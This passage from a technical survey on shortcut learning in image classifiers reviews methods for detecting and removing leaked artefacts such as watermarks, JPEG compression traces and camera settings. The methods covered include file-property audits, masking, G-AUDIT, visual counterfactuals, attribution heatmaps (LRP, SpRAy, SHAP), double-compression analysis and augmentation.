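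The baseline matters most when a property has many possible values. ImageNet's JPEG settings are an example, and chance could account for much of the V that Stojnić and colleagues measured for them. A team that tests 20 properties should also expect about one to score above 95% of its shuffled results by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold than 95%.

A positive result proves that the property and the label are linked in the dataset, but not that the pixels still contain a trace of the property or that a model uses it. The check can find differences that nobody could see, but it misses anything the file doesn't record, such as lighting, a watermark or the WebP compression of LSUN's photographs before they were converted to PNG.

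The table can still help the team find such a cue. When the team opens the 800-pixel images, it finds that they all come from one shop, which puts a badge in the bottom right corner.

### Why removing Exif tags does not remove the traces

Deleting Exif tags does not change the pixels, so a photograph taken at ISO 3,200 keeps its noise after the ISO tag is deleted. Ramos and colleagues predicted camera settings from pixels alone, so their classifiers would have done just as well on files without tags.

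Removing the tags can cause new problems. Many phones store a portrait photograph sideways and add a tag recording how to rotate it for display. If a program deletes this tag without rotating the pixels, the photograph stays sideways, and labels with many phone pictures will then have many sideways images. Programs that save the image again as a JPEG also compress it again.

Dataset builders have good reason to delete tags before publication, since they may contain the photographer's location. But they should first copy the harmless tags to a separate table so that others can still repeat the count by label.

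### Training a classifier that cannot see the object

The next check is to train a classifier on information that should be useless for the task. The simplest version uses only file properties. In the invented audit, the rule "800 pixels wide means kettle" correctly labels 600 kettles and 800 teapots, or 70% of the images.

To check whether the pixels also leak the label, the team covers the object in every image and trains a network on what remains. The team then tests the network on 400 other images, half with each label, where guessing would rarely exceed 55% accuracy.

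| What the network receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything except the object | 69% |
| Everything except the object and the bottom right corner | 58% |
| One average colour per image | 52% |

The corner clearly reveals the label. Since 58% is still above chance, something else does too, but this could be image content, such as a hob under the kettle. Average colour shows no sign of a leak.

How the team covers the object affects the result. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) that a mask cut exactly around an object still shows its shape, while a rectangle around it can hide much of the surroundings. Ramos and colleagues avoided the first problem by covering the same central area in every image. They chose its size by testing how well encoders could still recognise ImageNet's classes at different mask sizes. In a revised version of their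 paper, they make each encoder's resize size equal to its crop size and add the mask after cropping, because cropping a masked image could remove part of the visible border.

Training a classifier on blurred images, or on only the average colour of each image, can reveal leaks through colour or brightness. Blurring and averaging destroy most compression marks and camera noise, so the classifier can fail even if those traces identify the label.

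Accuracy above chance proves that a leak is available. The main model may still ignore it, because it can also see the kettle.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, combined the first two checks in a procedure called G-AUDIT. For each recorded attribute A, such as image width, they measure how much it reveals about the label Y. They call this the attribute's utility and base it on mutual information:

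$$\text{MI}(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the kettle audit, knowing the width reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the mutual information is 0.12 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also correct for chance, since an attribute with many categories appears informative even when it is not.

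They then train a network to predict the attribute from the image, and measure how detectable the attribute is by how well the network predicts it. A network might predict the year of a skin photograph by recognising cancer, if cancer was more common in some years' images. When the label affects how the image looks, as a disease does, they prevent this by training a separate network on the images of each label.

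G-AUDIT was tested on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin photographs, which were divided into malignant and benign for the test. All the images were first resized and cropped to the same size.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
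| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The two measures are useful together. Age helps predict the diagnosis, but the networks could hardly detect it from the pixels. They could partly detect skin colour, which doesn't help predict the diagnosis in this dataset. Year, height and width are high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size stands in for the camera or the clinic. The networks could still detect the original size even though all the images had been made the same size.

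Drenkow and colleagues tested how much harm attributes with seemingly small utility values of about 0.05 could do. They planted an artificial, fully detectable attribute of similar utility, trained classifiers on the altered data, and tested them on images where the attribute indicated the wrong diagnosis. The AUC was about 0.2 lower than when the link between attribute and diagnosis held. This estimates the worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and rarely indicate the wrong diagnosis in every image.

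Drenkow and colleagues say that G-AUDIT would automatically detect shortcuts that other researchers found by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays, but it can do so only if someone has recorded which images have a watermark. They also left out images with missing attributes, although missing values were among the most detectable attributes in a table of intensive-care records that they audited in the same paper.

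### Adding and removing the artefact

The team's main model classifies 94% of the 400 test images correctly. To find out whether it uses the badge, the team has to change the badge and nothing else. The team pastes the badge onto the 160 test teapots without one and covers it on the 120 test kettles that have one. As a control, the team repeats both edits with a plain patch of the same size that neither adds nor hides a badge.

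| Test images | Errors before editing | Errors after changing the badge | Errors with the control patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 teapots without a badge | 6 | 38 | 10 |
| 120 kettles with a badge | 2 | 14 | 3 |

Adding the badge to teapots causes 32 more errors, but adding the plain patch causes 4, so the badge's appearance accounts for about 28 errors, or 18% of these teapots. Covering the badge accounts for about 11 errors, or 9% of the kettles. The classifier therefore uses the badge but recognises most kettles and teapots without it.

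The control should cover the same area in the same place where possible. On the teapots, the patch goes in the bottom right corner, where the badge would be. On the kettles, it has to go in another corner, which is a weaker control because that corner may show something different. For a half-transparent watermark, scrambled strokes are a better control than a solid patch. For logos, the control can be other logos. Qraitem and colleagues compared the logos their search selected with random ones from the same collection.

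Some artefacts are hard to add or remove separately. Compressing a photograph again adds new marks without reliably erasing the old ones, and no edit can turn a phone picture into exactly what another camera would have recorded. PairCams solves the camera problem by using real pairs of photographs, but this takes much more work than editing.

A clear difference from the control proves that the artefact changes the model's predictions, but not that the model learned this from the dataset, since a logo may simply resemble the object. The count by label can show whether it did. The test also covers only artefacts that someone has thought to insert.

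### Splitting the data by source

A split by source puts all the images from one website, hospital or contributor in either the training set or the test set. The model then can't use what it learned about a particular source when it is tested, and its accuracy should fall if it had relied on that. Ramos and colleagues split by photographer. The fairest comparison is with a random split that has the same number of training images and the same mix of labels.

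Testing on held-out sources requires training the main model again, usually several times with different sources left out. It can reveal a leak that nobody has identified, but not one that all the sources share. If every kettle shop puts a badge in the corner of its photos, a new shop's badges will help the model as much as the old ones did.

If accuracy falls on a source that was left out of training, the cause may be an artefact, but it may also be a difference in the objects pictured. For example, hundreds of a shop's pictures may show the same three kinds of kettle, and a model that has learned to recognise those three will do worse on pictures from elsewhere. The team can't run this check if each label comes from its own source, because leaving out a source would remove its label from training.

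### Generating pictures that reveal a cue

The search that Boreiko and colleagues used to find the "granny smith" watermark produces images called visual counterfactuals, which can show a cue that nobody suspected. By contrast, a classifier trained on covered images can reveal that a leak exists but not what it is, and an editing test requires someone to suspect a cue first. Ideally, a visual counterfactual would make the smallest realistic change that alters a prediction. In practice, the search maximises the model's confidence in a target class while keeping the change within a fixed limit.

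The search starts from a photograph. At each step, the program calculates which pixel changes would raise the probability of the target class fastest, and finds the permitted picture s that goes furthest in that direction. It then moves part of the way there:

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,x_{\text{old}}+\gamma\,s$$

where γ is between 0 and 1. The average of two permitted pictures is also permitted, so the search never exceeds the limit. Boreiko and colleagues use 75 steps and repeat the search from five random starting points.

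In one study, 18 machine-learning researchers judged only 38% of these pictures realistic, though 63% showed meaningful features of the target class. But an unrealistic picture can still reveal a cue. Changing a picture of a coral reef to target "tiger shark" produced a shark, while targeting "white shark" produced a grid, because many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver.

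A counterfactual shows that a feature can raise the model's confidence, but other checks are needed to establish where the feature comes from and how much it matters. Boreiko and colleagues ran such checks after noticing text-like shapes in their "granny smith" counterfactuals. They found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 images in the class, 53 of them from iStockphoto, and then pasted the iStockphoto watermark onto test images.

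The method is probably poor at finding compression leaks. It works only on networks trained to resist tiny changes to an image, and compression marks are tiny changes. Even if the method did add compression marks to an image, a person would be unlikely to recognise them.

### Searching a model's internal units

Researchers can also look for units inside a network that respond to an artefact, as Bykov and colleagues did by comparing images with and without random text.

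When thousands of units are tested, a few will separate any two groups slightly by chance, as also happens when many file properties are tested. With 998 images in each group, however, the researchers' measure of separation, d, would rarely exceed about 0.55 by chance, even among 2,000 units, and some of the units they found exceeded 0.95. Such a unit shows that the network can detect the text, but the final layer may give the unit little weight. The search also finds only the marks that the researchers chose to insert.

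Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes without choosing the marks first. A network's score for a class is a sum of contributions from its last internal features. For each class, they found the combinations of contributions that vary most among its training images. One combination for "hummingbird", for instance, distinguishes pictures with a bird feeder from those without. The score for class k then becomes

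$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l(x)+\text{constant}$$

where α<sub>l</sub> is what combination l adds to the score. For each of the 128 most variable combinations, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to make α<sub>l</sub> as large as possible. They kept the ten whose pictures gave the highest confidence in the class.

A researcher then looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α<sub>l</sub>, and heatmaps. If these consistently showed something other than the class object, the researcher labelled the combination spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

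To confirm that these features could mislead a model, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the feature without the object. They collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, mostly from the nine million images in OpenImages. For example, four networks labelled some photographs of feeders without birds "hummingbird". Such photographs are more convincing evidence than pasted or masked images because they have no editing marks. But Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of the four networks had misclassified, so the collection is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

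Few of these features are likely to be artefacts in the sense used here. The main examples are bird feeders, graffiti on freight cars and flags on flagpoles, all of which are part of the scene. The researcher also had to recognise an object in the generated picture, which rules out compression marks and camera noise. The 322 features are therefore weak evidence of how many artefacts ImageNet leaks.

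The number of features the search missed is also unknown. An earlier search, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, used looser criteria and found 630 features in 357 classes, but missed the hummingbird feeder and the graffiti.

### Automated audits

Measuring how many shortcuts a search misses requires models whose shortcuts are known. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 such models to test SAIA, an automated auditor based on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each test model combines an object detector with a detector for a second attribute and lowers its score when that attribute is absent. For example, a bird detector may give its full score only to birds on a beach.

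SAIA proposes an attribute that might matter, generates or edits images to test it, and reads the model's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, it generates one set of images that should score high and another that should score low. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts again. It can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues report that this self-check significantly improved its conclusions. In tests on real models, SAIA found that CLIP uses classrooms to recognise teachers and that the detector YOLOv8 uses crosswalks to recognise pedestrians.

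Success on these 130 models would not carry over directly to detecting leaked artefacts. The planted attributes include colour, material, background and demographic traits, which a language model can name and an image generator can draw. None of SAIA's tools is designed to change JPEG quality or camera noise, and the generated images have their own processing traces.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes a statistical audit instead. It tests a suspected shortcut over a whole dataset, gives a p-value for accepting or rejecting it, and shows which image regions are involved. A small p-value is evidence that the model relies on the shortcut, but with enough images even a trivial reliance can produce one. The method also uses attributions, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction, so its result depends on their accuracy.

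## Do explanation heatmaps show the artefact a model relies on?

An attribution heatmap scores each pixel or region of an image by its estimated contribution to a model's prediction. Heatmaps have led researchers to real watermarks, including the source tag on the horse photographs. But they can highlight a watermark that a model has not learned to use, and they often miss less visible artefacts such as blur. When a heatmap highlights a possible artefact, an insertion test is still needed to check whether the model relies on it.

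### What a heatmap claims

The simplest heatmaps use gradients. For each pixel value x<sub>i</sub>, the program calculates

$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where f is the model's score for a class. S<sub>i</sub> is large if a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse photographs, divides up the score itself. It starts at the network's output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit j passes its relevance R<sub>j</sub> to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z<sub>ij</sub>:

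$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Unit i's contribution to unit j is typically its activation times the weight of the connection between them. Each layer passes on all the relevance it receives, so the pixels' relevances add up to the class score. Positive relevance supports the class, and negative relevance counts against it.

Gradient heatmaps and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose a class score is 3a + b, where a is a pixel on the object with value 1, and b is a pixel in a watermark with value 10. The gradients are 3 and 1, so a gradient heatmap highlights the object. LRP gives relevances of 3 and 10, which add up to the score of 13, so its heatmap highlights the watermark.

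Both heatmaps are correct. The gradient shows which pixel would change the score most if its value changed slightly, and LRP shows which pixel contributed most to the present score. In a real, nonlinear network, neither reliably predicts how removing the whole watermark would change the score.

### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Nobody can look carefully at thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and links each one to the ones most like it. It then searches for groups with few links between them.

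SpRAy uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links between heatmaps to estimate how many groups there are. If the heatmaps fall into four completely separate groups, the four smallest eigenvalues are zero and the fifth is larger. In practice the groups overlap a little, so researchers look for a clear jump between one eigenvalue and the next. They then inspect a few images from each group.

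The researchers found the horse classifier's four strategies this way. With SpRAy, they also found the blue padding around aeroplane pictures, which they had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

Anders and colleagues adapted SpRAy to ImageNet, where inspecting the eigenvalues of 1,000 classes by hand would take too long. They gave each class a separability score, which is high when the class's groups of heatmaps are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The classes with the highest scores are the first to inspect.

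The first test of the score used handwritten digits. In each of ten datasets, about 20% of the images of one digit were coloured. A network was trained on each dataset and then tested on images that all had that colour. The score was high for most networks that had learned the colour as a shortcut. But it was close to zero for the network trained with coloured eights, even though that network often mislabelled coloured digits as eights.

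The colours did not change any shapes or positions. SpRAy could detect them because Anders and colleagues kept the relevance of the red, green and blue values separate, whereas many heatmaps add the three together.

On ImageNet, they compared the scores with their own judgement of which classes contained a suspicious artefact. The two agreed well among the 20 highest-scoring classes. Among the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones, the score was little better than chance at identifying classes with artefacts, so a low score does not show that a class is free of them.

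A high score does not prove a shortcut either. "Laptop" scored highest because many of its pictures show the same computer, rendered from the same angle with different patterns on the lid. In "mountain bike", the most distinct group had a grey border and a watermark. But in "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, looked like a shortcut. The "garbage truck" watermark also formed a clear group, even though it affected accuracy only weakly.

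### A test with a known right answer

A heatmap is hard to check when nobody knows what the model uses. Zhou and colleagues solved this by building datasets in which a model could score well only by using a planted artefact.

They started with pairs of bird species that a network often confused, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each species and used 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. They kept each photograph's label with probability r and otherwise switched it to the other species in the pair. In the main test, r was 0.5, so the bird in the photograph did not help predict the new label.

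They then added an artefact to every photograph with one of the two new labels and left those with the other label unchanged. The table describes the five artefacts they used.

| Artefact | What it changed | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral blur | Everything outside a central circle | A moving camera, or editing that emphasises the subject |
| Central brightness shift | A central circle, darkest in the middle | Time of day or artificial light |
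| Striped hue shift | The colours in a vertical stripe | Errors in colour conversion |
| Striped noise | Random pixels in a vertical stripe | Lossy compression or data lost in transmission |
| Watermark | "IMG" and four random digits, placed at random within a rectangle | A mark naming the photographer or organisation |

A model that did not use the artefact would have an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% in the main test. It could do better by luck, but the chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>, so any model with that accuracy must be using the artefact.

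Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random artefact. About 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy, and the main test used only these. For each heatmap, they calculated the share of the total importance that fell inside the region where the artefact could appear:

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the score of pixel i, F is the region and D is the number of pixels. They counted the same region in images without the artefact, because a model can also use the artefact's absence. The share should be close to 100% for every image. For a random heatmap, it would be about equal to the fraction of the picture that the region covers.

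They compared five methods. Gradient works as described above, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. GradCAM builds a heatmap from the responses of the network's filters. LIME divides the image into patches and fits a linear model to estimate how much each patch matters. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

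No method consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, but its success depended heavily on the artefact. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark when it was present than when the model relied on its absence.

Three further tests also gave mostly poor results.

| What changed | What a good heatmap should do | What the heatmaps did |
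|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rose during training | Give the artefact more importance as the model relied on it more | SHAP did so most clearly for watermarks; other trends were slight or noisy |
| The artefact became fainter | Continue to highlight it if the model still used it | SHAP highlighted faint watermarks less; the other methods showed no consistent trend |
| The bird became a better clue (r rose from 0.5 to 1) | Stay within the range that Shapley values allow | SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks, and Gradient did so only on images that had the watermark |

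The allowed range in the last test comes from dividing the credit for a model's accuracy between the artefact and the rest of the picture. A perfect model scores 100% with the artefact alone, at most r with the rest alone, and 50% with neither. The Shapley value averages what the artefact adds to nothing (50 points) and what it adds to the rest (at least 1 − r). Divided by the total gain of 50 points, this gives

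$$\text{artefact's share}\;\ge\;\frac{\tfrac12\big[0.5+(1-r)\big]}{0.5}=1.5-r$$

If 80% of the birds keep their original labels, the artefact should therefore get at least 70% of the credit.

The 69% share in the main test is a better result than it seems, because pixels inside the region had on average about 3.3 times as much importance as pixels outside, a difference a person might well notice. The result for faint artefacts is more worrying, because people need heatmaps most for artefacts they cannot see.

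The colour and compression artefacts also only roughly imitate real ones. A real colour conversion error changes the whole image, and JPEG compression leaves marks in every block. Zhou and colleagues had to confine the artefacts to part of the image, because every heatmap would score 100% if they covered all of it. Their test therefore can't show how well heatmaps reveal real compression.

### Artefacts that nobody suspects

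Zhou and colleagues knew where to look in each heatmap. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) covers the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the artefact is. In sets of X-rays and dog photographs, the researchers linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the artefact if adding it to pictures of other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the linked class.

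Heatmaps could confirm reliance on the tag or the stripes if the user already suspected them and chose images that contained them, but they were less effective for blur. They also falsely indicated that normal models relied on an artefact. When the images contained no artefact, heatmaps from affected and normal models were too similar to tell the models apart reliably.

Results were even less favourable in a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use. Without a warning about possible artefacts, none of the explanations helped them detect that the classifier relied on one. With a warning, heatmaps still didn't help. The only explanation that helped was a method that tests whether the model uses a named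 concept, such as "stripes", and it helped only when the artefact was visible.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that heatmaps may contain information that people cannot see. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple drawn shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap whether the network relied on the artefact, and tested it on heatmaps from networks that were not used to train it.

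| Planted artefact | Accuracy from one heatmap |
|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 79.9% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% |
| Random noise over the whole picture | 71.7% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The noise result matters most for compression and camera traces because, like the noise, they cover the whole picture. A heatmap has no specific region to highlight for such an artefact, but a model's reliance on it can still change the heatmap in ways that a program can detect.

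This is not yet a practical way to find unknown artefacts. To train the classifier, Cardozo and colleagues first needed many networks that they knew relied on a particular artefact. A team that can make such networks already knows which artefact to look for and could probably test its own model more directly.

### Heatmaps that highlight a watermark regardless of training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps highlight a watermark because the model has learned to use it or because it stands out. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a light, translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it was useless for telling them apart. The third had no watermarks.

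They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the networks' AUC on test images with the watermark distributed in the same three ways.

| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
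| Half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first group of networks had clearly learned to use the watermark as a shortcut and the second had not, so a useful heatmap should give the watermark much more importance in the first group.

Clark and colleagues used five heatmap methods. They included two versions of LRP, with the same settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They measured the relative importance of the watermark (RIW):

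$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermark}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}$$

The next table shows the results for three of the methods on watermarked test images, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Watermarks in training | Integrated Gradients | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Half of each | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
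| None | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The heatmaps gave the watermark almost as much importance when it was useless as when it was a shortcut. They gave it the most importance in networks trained on images without it. A simple edge filter, which uses no model, gave a similar value of 1.7.

Across the five methods, whether a test image had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or useless during training explained only 2% to 3%. This second effect was statistically significant, but far too small to be useful to someone looking at one heatmap.

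Clark and colleagues then reversed the number scale, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The networks classified the reversed images about as well as before, but LRP-ε and a version of SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This may be because LRP calculates a pixel's contribution as its value times a weight, so a bright pixel stored as a number near zero gets almost no relevance. LRP-αβ and one other method still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond more to edges.

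A second experiment tested an artefact that covers the whole picture. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs in a dataset and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images reached an AUC of 96.8%, which fell to 64.3% when lightness no longer indicated the label.

Heatmaps usually show where the important pixels are, which is little help when the artefact is a change in lightness. Clark and colleagues instead measured how much importance went to lightness rather than hue or saturation. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained. The exception was Deconvolution, an older method that traces a prediction back through the network's filters. It singled out darkened and lightened images only in networks that had learned the shortcut. It showed no such advantage in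 the watermark experiment, so it may not work as well for other artefacts.

### Does the salience study undermine the horse case?

Clark and colleagues argue that the heatmaps of horse pictures may have highlighted the source tag because it stood out, and that researchers should re-examine similar successes. Their results show that a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag from horse pictures and pasted it onto a car, so the conclusion about the horse classifier doesn't rest on heatmaps alone.

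In that study, the heatmaps also differed between two models given the same horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the tag, while the neural network's highlighted the horse and rider. This matches how the two models responded when the researchers removed the tag. If the heatmaps depended only on the picture, both should have highlighted the tag. However, the two models have very different designs and LRP uses different rules for them, so this comparison is less controlled than Clark and colleagues' experiment.

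The salience study is also limited because it used one type of small network, default settings for the heatmap methods, and a watermark that was only four times as common on dogs as on cats. Clark and colleagues averaged absolute relevance values, which hides whether a pixel counted for or against a class. A network that has learned to associate the watermark with dogs should give it positive relevance for "dog".

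A heatmap may also correctly highlight a watermark that is not a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked pictures, so the mark did affect their predictions. Networks trained on the balanced set may have learned to correct for it. If a watermark brightens part of a dog, a network can use the surrounding watermark pixels to adjust for the change. This helps the network recognise the dog, even though the watermark does not indicate the label. Clark and colleagues warn that trying to remove this use of the watermark could make a good model worse.

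### Comparing heatmaps across models

Salience is less of a problem when researchers compare several models on the same images, because the watermark stands out equally for every model. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes such a test, using networks trained to tell horses from zebras with different shares of watermarked training images. The researchers divided the test pictures into segments, such as the watermark and parts of the scene, and ranked these by average LRP relevance.

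With 25% of the images watermarked, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, where 1 is the most important, yet accuracy on watermarked and clean test sets differed by only 3.6 points. As the share of watermarked images rose further, the rank improved only to about 1.5, but the accuracy difference grew to 50 points and the network eventually used only the watermark. The heatmaps gave an early warning but did not reliably indicate how strongly the network relied on the shortcut. The watermark's salience may also explain part of its high rank at 25%.

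*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead traces an error back to pixels in the training images. In one test, the researchers added a patch to some training pictures of dogs and then to test pictures of ships. For each ship picture, the method found the training images that contributed most to the error and highlighted the responsible pixels. As the patch became more common in training, more of the highlighted pixels fell inside it. The method can lead directly to the images that need fixing, but the researchers checked only five test images for each share of patched training pictures.

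Both tests used a visible mark in part of the picture. In a similar test with coloured blocks, *Hide and Seek* (2026) also requires an explanation to give less importance to the picture's real content as the model relies more on the blocks.

The statistical audit in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* compares how important each region of an image is to three models: the model under test, one trained on balanced data for the same task, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as which hospital a scan came from. A region probably contains the shortcut if it matters more to the tested model than to the model trained on balanced data, and also matters to the attribute model.

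This should cancel much of the effect of salience, since a bright watermark would stand out for all three models. But it requires labels for the suspected attribute and enough data to train a balanced model. It also works poorly for compression or a colour cast, which can affect the whole image.

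## What removes these shortcuts, and what does it cost?

The surest remedy is to take every label's images from the same sources in the same proportions. If a shop supplies a third of the kettle photographs and a third of the teapot photographs, its logo no longer helps tell kettles from teapots. Matching also removes cues that nobody has noticed, as long as each source handles all its images the same way.

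Balancing the sources across labels means discarding data. In the invented audit, the shop supplied 600 of the 1,000 kettles and 200 of the 1,000 teapots. To give both labels the same share of shop images, the team can keep at most 200 images of each label from the shop and 400 of each from elsewhere, so it has to discard 800 of its 2,000 images. Balancing may also be incomplete. Stojnić and colleagues evened out the topics for each combination of camera settings in a LAION subset, but settings and topics were still linked.

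A team that has identified a watermark can delete just the images that contain it. Anders and colleagues argue that this also discards useful views of the object. In the hypothetical carton class, it would remove 400 of 1,300 images.

Painting out the watermark keeps the images in the dataset, but software can only estimate what was under an opaque mark. The repair may leave a smooth patch, and if most of the patched images are cartons, the patch becomes the new cue. Repairing similar areas in other classes at the same rate would avoid this. Adding a watermark is much easier than removing one, so several remedies add the artefact to other classes instead.

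### Why one JPEG quality does not erase earlier compression

Saving every image at the same JPEG quality makes the file headers alike, but the pixels still reflect the earlier compression. If the first compression used step size Q₁ and the second uses Q₂, the number stored for an original coefficient S is approximately

$$k=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{S}{Q_1}\right)\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}\right)$$

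according to *Block-level Double JPEG Compression Detection for Image Forgery Localization* (2020). The formula ignores the small errors from rounding pixels between the two compressions.

Suppose the kettle photographs had a step of 10 and the teapot photographs a step of 4, and the team resaves them all with a step of 3. The kettles' coefficients were multiples of 10, so their new files store 0, 3, 7, 10 and so on. The teapots' coefficients were multiples of 4, so their new files store 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on. Every file now has the same quality, but a stored 5 can come only from a teapot. Rounding errors blur this pattern in practice, but *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) shows regular peaks and gaps in an image saved at quality 70 and then at 90.

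Lowering the quality of the second compression would hide more of the pattern but also discard more of the picture. Compressing twice with the same quantisation table leaves few signs in the coefficient counts, but *A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) reports that some traces can still be detected.

Cropping each image at a random position before saving it again also helps, because the old and new grids of 8 by 8 blocks then line up in only one of 64 possible positions. The misalignment disrupts the pattern in the coefficients, but the old block edges stay in the picture. No later step can restore detail that the first compression removed, so heavily compressed kettles may remain blurrier than lightly compressed teapots.

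Recompressing each image at a random quality, regardless of its label, is probably more useful than recompressing them all at the same quality, because the network is then trained to recognise objects at many levels of compression.

### Random changes during training

Augmentation means changing training images at random while keeping their labels. A developer can counter the carton shortcut by overlaying a similar watermark on random images from every class.

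In the invented carton class, seeing the mark multiplies the odds of "carton" by about 308. If the developer stamps a random half of all images, the mark is on about 65.4% of cartons and 50.1% of other images, and the multiplier falls to 1.3. The absence of a mark still multiplies the odds of "carton" by 0.69, because stamping halves the number of unmarked images in every class. Stamping only the other classes, until the mark is as common there as on cartons, would remove both cues.

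Li and colleagues tested random overlays on a ResNet-50 by retraining only its last layer. Before retraining, adding watermarks to the test images lowered accuracy by 25.4 points and raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After retraining, the drop was 5.8 points and the rise on cartons was 14. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, from 76.39% to 76.32%. This is a large improvement for little effort, but it may not carry over to other kinds of watermark because the training and test watermarks were similar.

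Countering compression and camera traces requires changing the whole picture. Colour jitter randomly shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Blur weakens fine traces, and random greyscale conversion removes colour from some images. When a network is trained to give the same label after these changes, the features they alter become less useful for predicting it.

Stojnić and colleagues added all three to the usual augmentation when training a ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera settings, while using all three reduced both.

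| Measure | Usual augmentation | With jitter, blur and greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG distraction (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Resizing distraction (points) | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Camera-type distraction (points) | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-R | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | 26.4% | 30.0% |

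The last three rows are out-of-distribution tests, which use images unlike the training photographs. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

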